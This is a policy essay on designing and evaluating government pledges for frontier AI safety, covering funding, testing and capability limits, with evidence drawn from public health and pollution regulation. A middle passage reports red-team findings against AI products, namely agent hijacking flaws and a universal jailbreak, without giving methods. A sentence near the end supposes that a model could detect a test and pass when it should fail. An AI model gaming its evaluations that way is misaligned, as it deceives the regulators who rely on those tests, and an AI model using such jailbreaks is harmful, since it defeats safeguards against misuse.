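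Chayes and Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticise, had given a partial answer three years earlier. They accept that compliance and effectiveness differ, but argue that states usually design a treaty to change behaviour that causes a problem, so compliance can serve as "a fair first approximation surrogate for effectiveness", with exceptions such as whaling. They also doubt that anyone can measure compliance in general. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to express that record as a percentage.

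Their best point against the orchestra story is that governments often discover what they want while negotiating. A ministry may start talks with no policy on AI testing, hear what other countries have found, and start a programme before it signs anything. An assessor who compares the pledge with the government's plans on the day of signing will miss the effect of the talks, so assessors should use the plans that existed before the talks began. Even then, they have to judge whether the talks or something else, such as a frightening incident, changed the government's mind.

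An agreement can also appear effective because the problem was easy to solve. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, compares the Montreal Protocol with the convention on trade in endangered species. Relatively few factories made the chemicals that damage ozone, while millions of people could smuggle animals or plants. Better results from the Montreal Protocol would therefore not prove that its negotiators wrote better rules. Frontier AI resembles the ozone case as long as only a few companies build the models, but it becomes more like the smuggling case whenever one of them publishes its model's weights.

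### From the pledge to the harm, link by link

Bernauer, in *The effect of international environmental institutions*, proposes measuring an institution's effect by how much it contributes to reaching its goal, other things being equal. An assessor can estimate this for an AI pledge in four steps:

1. Write down every link that has to hold between keeping the pledge and reducing the harm.
2. Estimate how much of the risk each link deals with, assuming that the earlier links held.
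3. Multiply the estimates.
4. Subtract what would have happened without the pledge.

Suppose a government promises that its AI safety institute will test frontier models for biological dangers before release. The following estimates are invented. The models it tests account for 80% of the risk, its testers find 60% of the dangers in them, and developers act on 50% of the findings:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

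The tests therefore remove at most 24% of the targeted risk, and possibly less, because acting on a finding does not always end the danger. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse a request, but users might still get the same answer by rephrasing it. If fixes worked three-quarters of the time, the figure would fall to 18%.

Developers also test their own models and would have found and fixed some of the same dangers without the pledge. If they would have achieved half the reduction anyway, the pledge accounts for 12%. This adjustment is the additionality test that also applies to new spending. It is the step governments are most likely to leave out, because it can only make their pledge look worse.

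The chain also shows where an improvement would help most. Starting from 12%, an improvement of ten percentage points in a single link has these results:

| Link | Now | Improved | Reduction due to the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the models tested | 80% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Dangers found | 60% | 70% | 14.0% |
| Findings acted on | 50% | 60% | 14.4% |
| Reduction that would not have happened anyway | 50% | 60% | 14.4% |

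A ten-point improvement helps most at the weakest steps. Requiring developers to fix each serious danger or explain publicly why not might achieve slightly more than hiring more testers to find dangers, and cost much less, though many governments would naturally start with the hiring. The institute could gain as much by looking for dangers that developers are likely to miss. For example, government testers may have access to secret information about weapons that a company's staff cannot see.

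Counting models instead of risk can overstate a pledge's effect. An institute may test 80% of the models on the market, but if careless developers avoid testing, the tested models might carry only 40% of the risk. The pledge would then lower risk by 6%, half the original estimate. Testers may also find mostly the obvious dangers, and developers may fix mostly the easy ones, so an average over all findings can overstate how much of the serious risk is gone.

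An assessor should also give a range for each link. If coverage could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, detection from 30% to 80%, and each of the other two links from 30% to 70%, the pledge could account for between less than 2% and 35% of the risk. The four links are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest values together, but the range is still too wide for a government to claim 12% as a fact. The estimate is more useful for finding the weakest link than for producing a single figure.

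The multiplication covers only benefits. If a developer relaxes its own testing because it expects the institute to catch any problems, the assessor should subtract the dangers the developer then misses.

### The same chain for money and for compute

The links differ for other pledges. The next table, again with invented estimates, compares a promise to fund research on safeguards against biological misuse with a compute cap:

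| Step | Research spending | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| First link | Money reaches the intended research: 90% | Risk from models that would exceed the cap: 70% |
| Second link | Chance that the research produces a working safeguard: 30% | Such training that the cap prevents: 80% |
| Third link | Risk in models whose developers adopt it: 60% | Prevented risk that does not return through smaller models: 50% |
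| Fourth link | Misuse of those models that it stops: 50% | None |
| Product | 8% | 28% |
| Would not have happened anyway | 50% | 90% |
| Due to the pledge | 4% | 25% |

Different guesses could easily rank research above a cap, so the totals do not show that a cap is six times as good. They also leave out the benefits of useful models that the cap would prevent people from building.

The strongest link in the research pledge, getting the money to the right laboratories, is also the easiest to audit. Making sure that every euro arrived would raise the total only from 4% to 4.5%, while persuading every developer to adopt a successful safeguard would raise it to nearly 7%. A finance ministry may prefer to tighten the accounting because it knows how to do that, but adding a promise about adoption would do more good.

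The 4% is also an average across research that succeeds and research that fails. Seven times out of ten, the research produces nothing useful, and in the other cases it reduces the risk by about 13%. A government has not necessarily wasted its money if it funded sensible research that produced no result, so an assessor should judge a group of such projects together.

The third link matters most for the cap over time. As training becomes more efficient, more of the prevented risk returns in models below the cap. If this link fell from 50% to 20%, the pledge would account for only 10% of the risk. Perfect inspections would raise that to less than 13%, while lowering the cap enough to restore the link to 50% would raise it to 25%.

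### Health-security scores and COVID-19

Replacing invented estimates with real ones requires evidence that capacity and procedures lead to better results. Public health offers an unusually large test. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The scores mostly reflect inputs and procedures, such as laboratories, trained staff and emergency plans. The COVID-19 pandemic began shortly afterwards, which made it possible to compare the scores with how countries fared.

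An early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the index and a similar World Health Organization assessment with reported deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. Countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths, the opposite of what would be expected. The correlations were weak, at 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

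Timing explains some of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and death rates in the major EU countries and Britain early in the pandemic. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher preparedness scores now tended to have lower death rates. Anyone judging the index in the first few months of the pandemic would have reached the opposite conclusion.

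Reported deaths are also a poor basis for comparing countries. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, but sub-Saharan African countries only about 9%. Countries with good laboratories therefore looked worse partly because they recorded more of their deaths. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, who were much more likely to die of the disease.

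Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in normal years, so that undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths were counted too. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as the country's age structure would suggest.

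Higher scores were correlated with slightly more excess deaths before the age correction (0.11) and with fewer after it (−0.39). Among countries with similar incomes, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a global average ratio of 1.79. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, published during the pandemic, but the 2019 scores gave nearly identical results.

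However, the finding depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues used a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They argue that those estimates rely more on reported deaths. The objection is reasonable, but nobody has complete death records for many of these countries. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. They therefore had an interest in a favourable result, though they also published the results that showed no relationship.

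The question remains open even with corrected data. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used estimates from the same institute for 177 countries and adjusted for age and under-counting. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption.

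In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, the part of the index most closely related to fewer deaths was the "risk environment", which includes how effective the government is and how much the public trusts it. The United States had the highest overall score but only the 41st lowest death ratio among 57 high-income countries. It had many laboratories and plans, but its states followed different strategies and early rules delayed testing.

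A higher score may therefore partly reflect how rich and well-run a country is. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested this by comparing countries at similar levels of development. Across all 59 countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Among advanced economies alone, and among emerging ones alone, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit came from differences between rich and poorer countries. It doesn't prove that preparedness is useless, because a real effect is harder to detect in smaller groups and the sample leaves out poor countries without complete monthly death records.

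A future index of AI safety capacity would have the same problem. Countries with large institutes will mostly be rich countries with competent regulators, and some will also have more AI companies, more AI use and better records of incidents. These differences could affect how much harm a country suffers or reports, so the amount of harm would not necessarily show whether its institute had worked.

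### Required planning in American factories

There is better evidence that a required procedure can change results. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and draw up their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The rules set no pollution limits and prescribed no equipment. They resemble laws that require AI developers to write their own safety frameworks.

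Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tracked just over 31,000 factories and compared those under the new planning rules with those elsewhere. Factories that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change production to create less waste.

The comparison group is essential because reported toxic releases fell by 46% across the country in eleven years, under a national law that made manufacturers disclose them. A state that only compared its own factories before and after its planning rule would have credited the rule with much of that decline. Comparing changes also removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as size. It cannot fully rule out the effect of other changes particular to the 14 states during those years, such as growing public pressure on polluters.

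Factories reported their own releases, often as estimates, and federal inspectors visited only about 3% of firms a year. Some of the reported improvement could therefore have occurred without a real fall in pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can check them. A factory that expects an inspector may pollute less, but it may also stop under-reporting. The study compares states whose prevention programmes started at different times and had different features, and it too finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

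Bennear's result gives some support to process pledges that leave the details to companies. But a factory that uses less of a toxic chemical also buys less of it, so planning can reveal savings that managers had overlooked. An AI developer that delays a release to fix a danger usually loses money. Planning alone would therefore probably achieve less in AI, unless a regulator can object to a weak plan.

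### What government testing has changed in AI

Some government tests have led developers to change their products. In September 2025, OpenAI said the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day after the center reported them.

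Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in the same period and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering changes. Anthropic reported that month that government testers had also found ways around its safeguards, including a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question. Anthropic restructured part of its defences in response.

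These cases show that testing can find flaws and that finding them can lead to fixes. They are also fairly good evidence of additionality, since the companies had tested their own products and still missed the flaws. But they do not show how often testing leads to fixes. Companies have more reason to publicise a flaw they fixed than a warning they ignored, and nobody knows how many flaws the testers missed.

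Measuring safeguards directly does not show whether a kept pledge lowered risk. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to get around one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later, roughly a fortyfold increase. The institute's earlier findings may have contributed, but so may the developers' own research, private testers and fear of bad publicity. There is no comparable group of developers that had no involvement with the institute. Even a perfect estimate of its contribution would be in hours of work, and nobody knows how many attackers would give up between ten minutes and seven hours.

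Institutes could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. An institute that cannot test every model could randomly choose which of the less dangerous ones to test, then hire outsiders some months later to attack both the tested and untested models in that group. With enough models, comparing the results would show how much the institute's testing improved safeguards, but not how much harm it prevented.

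For the most capable models, which an institute should never leave untested, a developer could deposit a sealed list of the flaws it knows before the institute begins. If the developer lists 20 flaws, the institute finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then five of the institute's findings, or a third, are new. The overlap also gives an estimate of the total number of flaws. The institute found half of the developer's 20 flaws, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 flaws are half of about 30. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the obvious ones and miss many of the same subtle ones, so the true total is probably above 30 and the institute's share below half.

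## Choosing and combining the three forms

Commitments on money, procedures and results all have weaknesses, but a drafter still has to choose among them. Governments make much the same choice when they regulate companies, as do managers when they supervise staff. Researchers in both fields start by asking what the overseer can observe.

### Acts and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a company's work into planning, acting and results, and matches a kind of rule to each stage. For planning, a regulator can make the company study its own hazards and write a plan, but leave the plan's contents to the company. For acting, it can prescribe equipment or working methods. For results, it can set a limit, such as on workers' exposure to a chemical.

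Coglianese and Lazer generally favour limiting results when the regulator can measure them cheaply, because companies will then look for the cheapest way to comply. If the regulator can't do so, it can prescribe the technology, provided companies work in similar ways and their technology changes slowly. Required planning suits cases where results are difficult to measure and companies differ or change quickly.

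Meat inspection is one of their examples. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Under rules issued in 1996, each plant has to find the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any failures. Inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. Massachusetts requires less of factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals. They must write a plan for reducing their use of these chemicals, and a state-authorised planner must certify it, but they don't have to follow the plan and the public can't read it.

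Frontier AI seems suited to required planning, because disasters are too rare to measure and developers' methods change within months. California's rule that developers publish and follow a safety framework is an example. A government that promises such a rule to others should model it on the rules for meat plants, where inspectors can check the work, rather than on the Massachusetts rule.

Coglianese and Lazer also accept limits on a proxy that closely follows the result. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without installing a detector. A compute cap applies the same idea to AI but works less well, because the link between computation and capability changes every year. A model's score in a simulated attack is a closer proxy for the danger than the amount of computation.

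Students of organisations ask a similar question about employees. William Ouchi, a management scholar, argued in 1979 that a manager can supervise results if she can measure them, and behaviour if she understands how the work produces the result. If she can do neither, she has to choose people who share the organisation's aims. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted public agencies in a similar way in *Bureaucracy* (1989):

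| | Managers can see the results | Managers can't see the results |
|---|---|---|
| They can see the work | Tax office | Army in peacetime |
| They can't see the work | Army in wartime | Police patrol |

An AI safety institute most resembles the army in peacetime, in that outsiders can count its tests but nobody can count the disasters it prevented. Wilson observed that such agencies tend to care more about following procedures than about what the procedures achieve. A further problem, following Ouchi's argument, is that testers are still learning which tests predict danger. A process pledge therefore needs a duty to revise the tests, or it will lock in what the institutes knew when they signed.

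These theories fit relations between states poorly because they depend on someone being in charge. Coglianese and Lazer assume a regulator that wants the best for society and can punish companies that disobey. No such regulator has authority over the United States or China, and a state that dislikes a rule can refuse to sign it.

States also differ in what they can see. A British regulator may read a developer's internal records, but a Chinese official almost certainly won't. A government can therefore sensibly use different forms at home and abroad. It might limit its developers' test scores by law but promise other states only to run the tests and publish which models passed. Rival governments can't use Ouchi's last resort because they can't choose each other's officials, though exchanges of staff between institutes might create some shared standards.

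### What a promise does to allies and opponents

The form of a promise can also change how other people behave. Miller (2008), in *Outcome Commitments in Third-Party Intervention*, studied this with the war in Iraq in mind. In his model, a government fights insurgents with support from an outside power. The outside power can promise an input, such as a set number of troops, or an outcome, meaning a level of security it will maintain however much effort that takes. Security equals the government's effort plus the outside power's effort minus the insurgents' effort, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

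If the outside power promises a fixed input, the government and the insurgents each keep adding effort until another unit is no longer worth it to them. If it promises an outcome, their effort no longer makes any difference, because the outside power withdraws a unit for each one the government adds and adds a unit for each one the insurgents add. Both therefore stop trying, so an outcome promise helps the government only if the insurgents would otherwise have made the greater effort.

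The next table applies the cost formula from Miller's own example. The outside power contributes one unit of effort in every case.

| Effort if the outside power promises an input | Security with an input promise | Security with an outcome promise |
|---|---|---|
| Government 1, insurgents 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Government 1, insurgents 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Government 2, insurgents 1 | 2 | 1 |

Miller finds that a third strategy, which he calls benchmarking, beats both. The outside power promises to match any increase in the insurgents' effort in full and to reward the government's effort with more of its own. If all three parties have the same costs, the best reward is about 0.78 units of effort for each unit the government supplies. The insurgents again give up, the government does more than before, and security rises from 1 to about 3.2.

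These results depend on the strong assumptions that each side acts as a single decision-maker, all kinds of effort fit on one scale, and everybody believes the outside power. If the others only half believe it, an outcome promise discourages them less. Uncertainty also makes an outcome promise less attractive, because the outside power has to make up for any bad luck, and its costs rise faster than its effort. If the insurgents mainly want to make the outside power waste its resources, an outcome promise encourages them. Benchmarking also has the practical drawback that someone must decide in advance which acts to reward and then verify that they took place.

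Miller's warning about allies applies fairly well to AI. If a rich state guarantees to keep a partner's hospitals safe from AI-assisted attacks, the partner has less reason to pay for its own security team. Developers may likewise test less if a government promises that its institute will catch every dangerous model. A matching offer, such as "For every euro you spend on testers, we will add 80 cents," avoids this problem.

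The comparison is weaker for two governments racing to build AI, since each wants to be ahead but both would suffer from an accident. They could still borrow the idea of a matched effort. For example, one might promise that its largest training run will never exceed the other's. This would reward restraint, provided each could check the size of the other's runs.

### Pledges and voters

Leaders also make pledges with voters in mind. *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick, 2025) models a leader who wants re-election. An "honest" leader wants the same amount done about a global problem as the typical voter wants. A "captured" leader also serves an industry that wants less done. Voters don't know which kind they have. The leader sends a pledge to an international organisation, which publishes a report on it. The leader then decides how much to do.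 Before the election, voters see the report and get an imperfect view of the policy the leader chose.

A leader loses nothing by making a pledge in this model. If honest leaders promised more and voters rewarded them for it, captured leaders would make the same promise, and honest leaders would then be tempted to promise less to look different. In the only stable outcome, both kinds make ambitious pledges equally often, so voters learn nothing from the pledges and leaders do exactly as much as they would have done without them. A more precise report from the international organisation makes no difference, because the pledge it describes is uninformative.

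In Melnick's model, pledge-and-review thus fails to create the domestic pressure that its supporters expect, though it doesn't reduce effort. The pressure comes from policy instead, because voters take a good result as a sign of honesty, which leads both kinds of leader to do more than they would like. Melnick therefore suggests that international organisations should help voters see what governments have done rather than what they intend. He also finds that leaders would be indifferent between joining such an arrangement and staying out, so a long list of signatories is not evidence of ambition.

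The result depends on a free pledge, an organisation with no power to punish, and voters who care about the subject. Few people choose a government for its AI testing. A promise of €40 million that parliament has already approved also isn't free, and voters could reasonably learn something from it. Melnick's argument therefore counts most against vague safety promises at summits, and much less against clauses that cost money from the first year.

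### Legal force, depth and monitoring

Drafters also have to decide how binding, how demanding and how closely monitored a pledge will be. Raustiala argues that these choices affect one another, and that governments that insist on a legally binding pledge may have to accept less demanding duties or weaker monitoring. He also expects powerful states to shape agreements to their liking, so that weaker states have to make the bigger changes. In AI, that would mean a limit set just above what the largest developers already planned to build.

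In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman explains why states don't add every device that would strengthen a promise. Such devices make states more likely to comply, but they also increase the losses from a violation, and the parties together bear a net loss. Guzman's reply to Raustiala, *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* (Opinio Juris, 2008), adds that non-binding agreements almost never include procedures for settling disputes. The signatories of an AI declaration will therefore probably have no procedure for resolving a dispute over whether a model crossed a threshold, so they have to settle as much as possible beforehand in the wording.

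Some evidence suggests that drafters worry too much that monitoring will deter countries from joining. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. More countries joined treaties that offered financial or technical help, and treaties that had procedures for settling disputes.

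Removing inspections from a pledge may therefore win no extra signatures, while offering to train other countries' testers might win several. The evidence for AI is only indirect, however. The data cover treaties that governments finished, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that talks on the hardest problems may never produce one. An inspector in a data centre could also learn far more valuable secrets than a fisheries inspector could.

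### A procedure for choosing

No form suits every state. A ministry can narrow the choice by answering three questions in order:

1. *Does the state host frontier developers?* If it does, a testing duty should be at the centre of its pledge, because it has legal power over the people who build the models. If it doesn't, it can contribute money and staff, keep untested models out of its market, and promise to turn away developers who are trying to escape another country's limit. That last promise is cheapest to make before any developer has asked to come.
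2. *Do rivals trust its reports?* If they do, published accounts and summaries of tests may be enough. If they don't, the state should promise things that others can see for themselves, such as a statute, a joint test or a count of chips by foreign inspectors. A confidential test result won't reassure a government that suspects the tester.
3. *How soon does it expect the danger?* Hiring testers is slow, and research takes longer still. A testing law needs staff and an agreed protocol. An order to withdraw a model can take effect within days if the power to issue it already exists. The state should not rely on any clause that will start to work only after the danger has arrived.

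The answers lead to different pledges:

| State | Danger expected within a year | Danger expected later |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts developers, and rivals trust its reports | Use existing legal powers to hold back dangerous models, and report each case | Fund testers, require tests, then add a capability limit |
| Hosts developers, but rivals don't trust its reports | Declare large data centres and admit foreign inspectors | Fund verification research and joint tests, so that a limit can follow |
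| Hosts no developers, and rivals trust its reports | Keep out any model that a partner blocks | Pay for a laboratory shared with other states |
| Hosts no developers, and rivals don't trust its reports | Publish a law that keeps out blocked models, and let partners check what is on sale | Pay into a fund that a foreign auditor can examine |

Most ministries can't predict with any confidence when the danger will arrive. They should immediately start the slow work, such as hiring testers, and also adopt clauses that work quickly, such as a power to withdraw models, which does little harm if the danger turns out to be years away. Waiting for a better forecast before hiring testers would be the worst choice, because the delay does harm whether the danger is near or far off.

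The answers to these questions can also change. A state without developers may gain one when a foreign company builds a laboratory there, and a leak or a false report can quickly destroy trust. The pledge should therefore set a date for the government to answer the questions again.

### The dispute over which form to prefer

Advocates of binding limits, including Senator Sanders and the researchers behind the 2025 draft agreement, worry about an irreversible disaster. A test reveals a dangerous ability only after a developer has created it, and by then someone may have stolen the model or it may have done harm. Their strongest objection to common testing is that an institute can describe the danger accurately and still let the model go on sale. Against company commitments, they can argue that a developer who holds back alone loses customers to one who doesn't, so companies would break their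 promises just when keeping them mattered.

Other governments, such as those that signed the Paris declaration, have so far preferred common testing and reporting. They can argue that nobody yet knows where to set a limit, and that shared tests would supply the evidence. They can also object that a limit restrains only the states that obey it, so until inspectors can reliably find a hidden training run, honest states might let a state that cheats take the lead. Their best argument against relying on companies is that a developer who writes its own standard and picks its own auditor is largely assessing itself.

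A third group relies on commitments from the companies, as the White House did in September 2026. The companies know their models best and can change a safeguard in a day, while a treaty may take years to amend. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar point about companies' knowledge, but they assume that a regulator can check how companies use it. Supporters can object that a binding limit would give up medicines and cyber defences that stronger models might provide, to protect against a danger nobody can measure. They can add that government tests delay useful products and soon go out of date, and that sharing the results among several governments gives spies more targets.

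Company pledges are weakly enforced. *Click and Commit World Order* describes how public pledging has spread from states to companies, cities and universities, which risk only their reputations if they fail. That risk may be enough for a company whose customers care about safety and can tell whether it kept its word. OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research suggests that it isn't always enough, since outsiders had no figures to check.

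Much of this dispute is about facts. People have less need of a limit if they expect tests to find dangerous abilities in time, and less reason to fear a limit if they think inspectors could find a hidden data centre. On present evidence, common testing looks like the best choice for most governments, because institutes have found flaws that companies missed, whereas most of the technology for checking a low compute cap doesn't exist yet. However, someone who believes that the world couldn't recover from the first serious failure can reasonably prefer a poorly verified limit to a well-run test, even though testing has led to repairs of software flaws.

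Advocates of limits are right that a commitment only to test does not specify what happens after a bad result. A drafter can fix this without a treaty on superintelligence by setting a limit and stating what action must follow if the test shows it has been crossed.

### A pledge with one clause of each form

The following pledge is for a state that hosts developers and whose reports other states mostly trust. The figures are invented.

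1. *Money.* "In each financial year from April 2028 to March 2031, we will spend at least €60 million, in 2027 prices and excluding gifts, on the staff and computers our AI safety institute needs for the tests in clause 2. By 31 December each year, we will publish the audited amount and the number of full-time technical staff in post on 31 March."
2. *Testing.* "From 1 January 2029, no developer may release a model on the signatories' frontier list in our country until our institute has run it through their network attack simulation 100 times, using the strongest setup available to customers. The institute will finish within 45 days of receiving the model and send the results to the other signatories' institutes. On the day it finishes, it will publish the model's name, the dates of the test and whether the model passed."
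3. *Limit.* "No developer will sell or run in our country, outside a secured laboratory, a model that completes the simulation in more than one attempt in twenty. If our institute, or two other signatories' institutes, find that a model exceeds this limit, our regulator will order its withdrawal within 48 hours, and we will inform the other signatories within the same period. The model may return only after a new test puts it within the limit."

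The money in the first clause pays for the tests in the second, and those tests show whether the third applies. Because a model can't go on sale without a test, a shortage of testers would soon leave developers waiting, making it hard for a government to hide that it had underfunded its institute. The third clause pairs an outcome pledge with a stated action, so the regulator doesn't have to decide what to do during a crisis.

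Two other institutes together can also trigger a withdrawal, which guards against a government that protects its own company. Requiring two makes it harder for a single rival to remove a competitor's product with a false result. Two close allies could still do so, so a more cautious drafter might let the developer ask a third institute to repeat the test.

| Clause | Verifiability | Comparability | Tie to risk reduction |
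|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High: audited accounts and a staff count | Good in euros, but a poor measure of effort without a denominator | Weak alone, since money doesn't find dangers unless the testers are good |
| Testing | Fairly high: anyone can compare the published tests with the models on sale, and institutes can repeat them | High if all signatories use the same simulation and setup | Moderate, because a test protects people only if somebody acts on it |
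| Limit | High for models on sale, low for those used only inside a company | High for test scores, but the cost falls mainly on states with developers | Strongest of the three for network attacks, and none for biological weapons |

Chance also affects whether a model meets the limit. A model may succeed in five of 100 attempts and still pass. A model with a true success rate of 10%, twice the limit, would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would fail about 8% of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors but take longer and cost more, so the signatories should choose the number after deciding which error worries them more.

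### How the package could still fail

A government could keep all three clauses and still suffer a disaster that the simulation doesn't cover. A model that is poor at breaking into networks might still help someone make a pathogen. There isn't yet enough evidence to set a numerical limit for biological dangers, but the signatories could at least require a biological test and a meeting to discuss any result that worries one of them.

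The limit might also stop the wrong people, because it applies to developers in countries that signed, while a criminal can use a model hosted elsewhere. An order to withdraw a model wouldn't affect copies whose weights are already public. A model that detects the simulation could also pass when it should fail.

The signatories could also cover companies' internal use of models before release by starting the testing duty when a developer first gives a model access to its ordinary computers. Developers would resist handing over unfinished models, and the institute would need to test more versions of each one. The drafter could accept a shorter test at that stage and keep the full 100 attempts for the release.

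Linking the clauses also means that a failure in one can undermine the others. If the money, the test and the order to withdraw each worked four times out of five, independently, all three would work only about half the time. A shortage of testers might lead ministers to shorten the test or take models off the frontier list, and the limit would then appear to hold because nobody had tested the models properly. The signatories should announce any change to the list or the test before it takes effect, and let any other institute test a model that has been removed from the list.

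The order to withdraw a model is probably the step most likely to fail. By the time a foreign institute reports that a model exceeds the limit, hospitals and banks may depend on it, and its developer may be among the country's largest companies. A minister with 48 hours to switch it off will face objections from all of them. Parliament can make the decision easier by giving it to a regulator whom ministers can't dismiss for making it, and by requiring important users to keep a second model ready. The government could also rehearse a withdrawal with a model that few people use.
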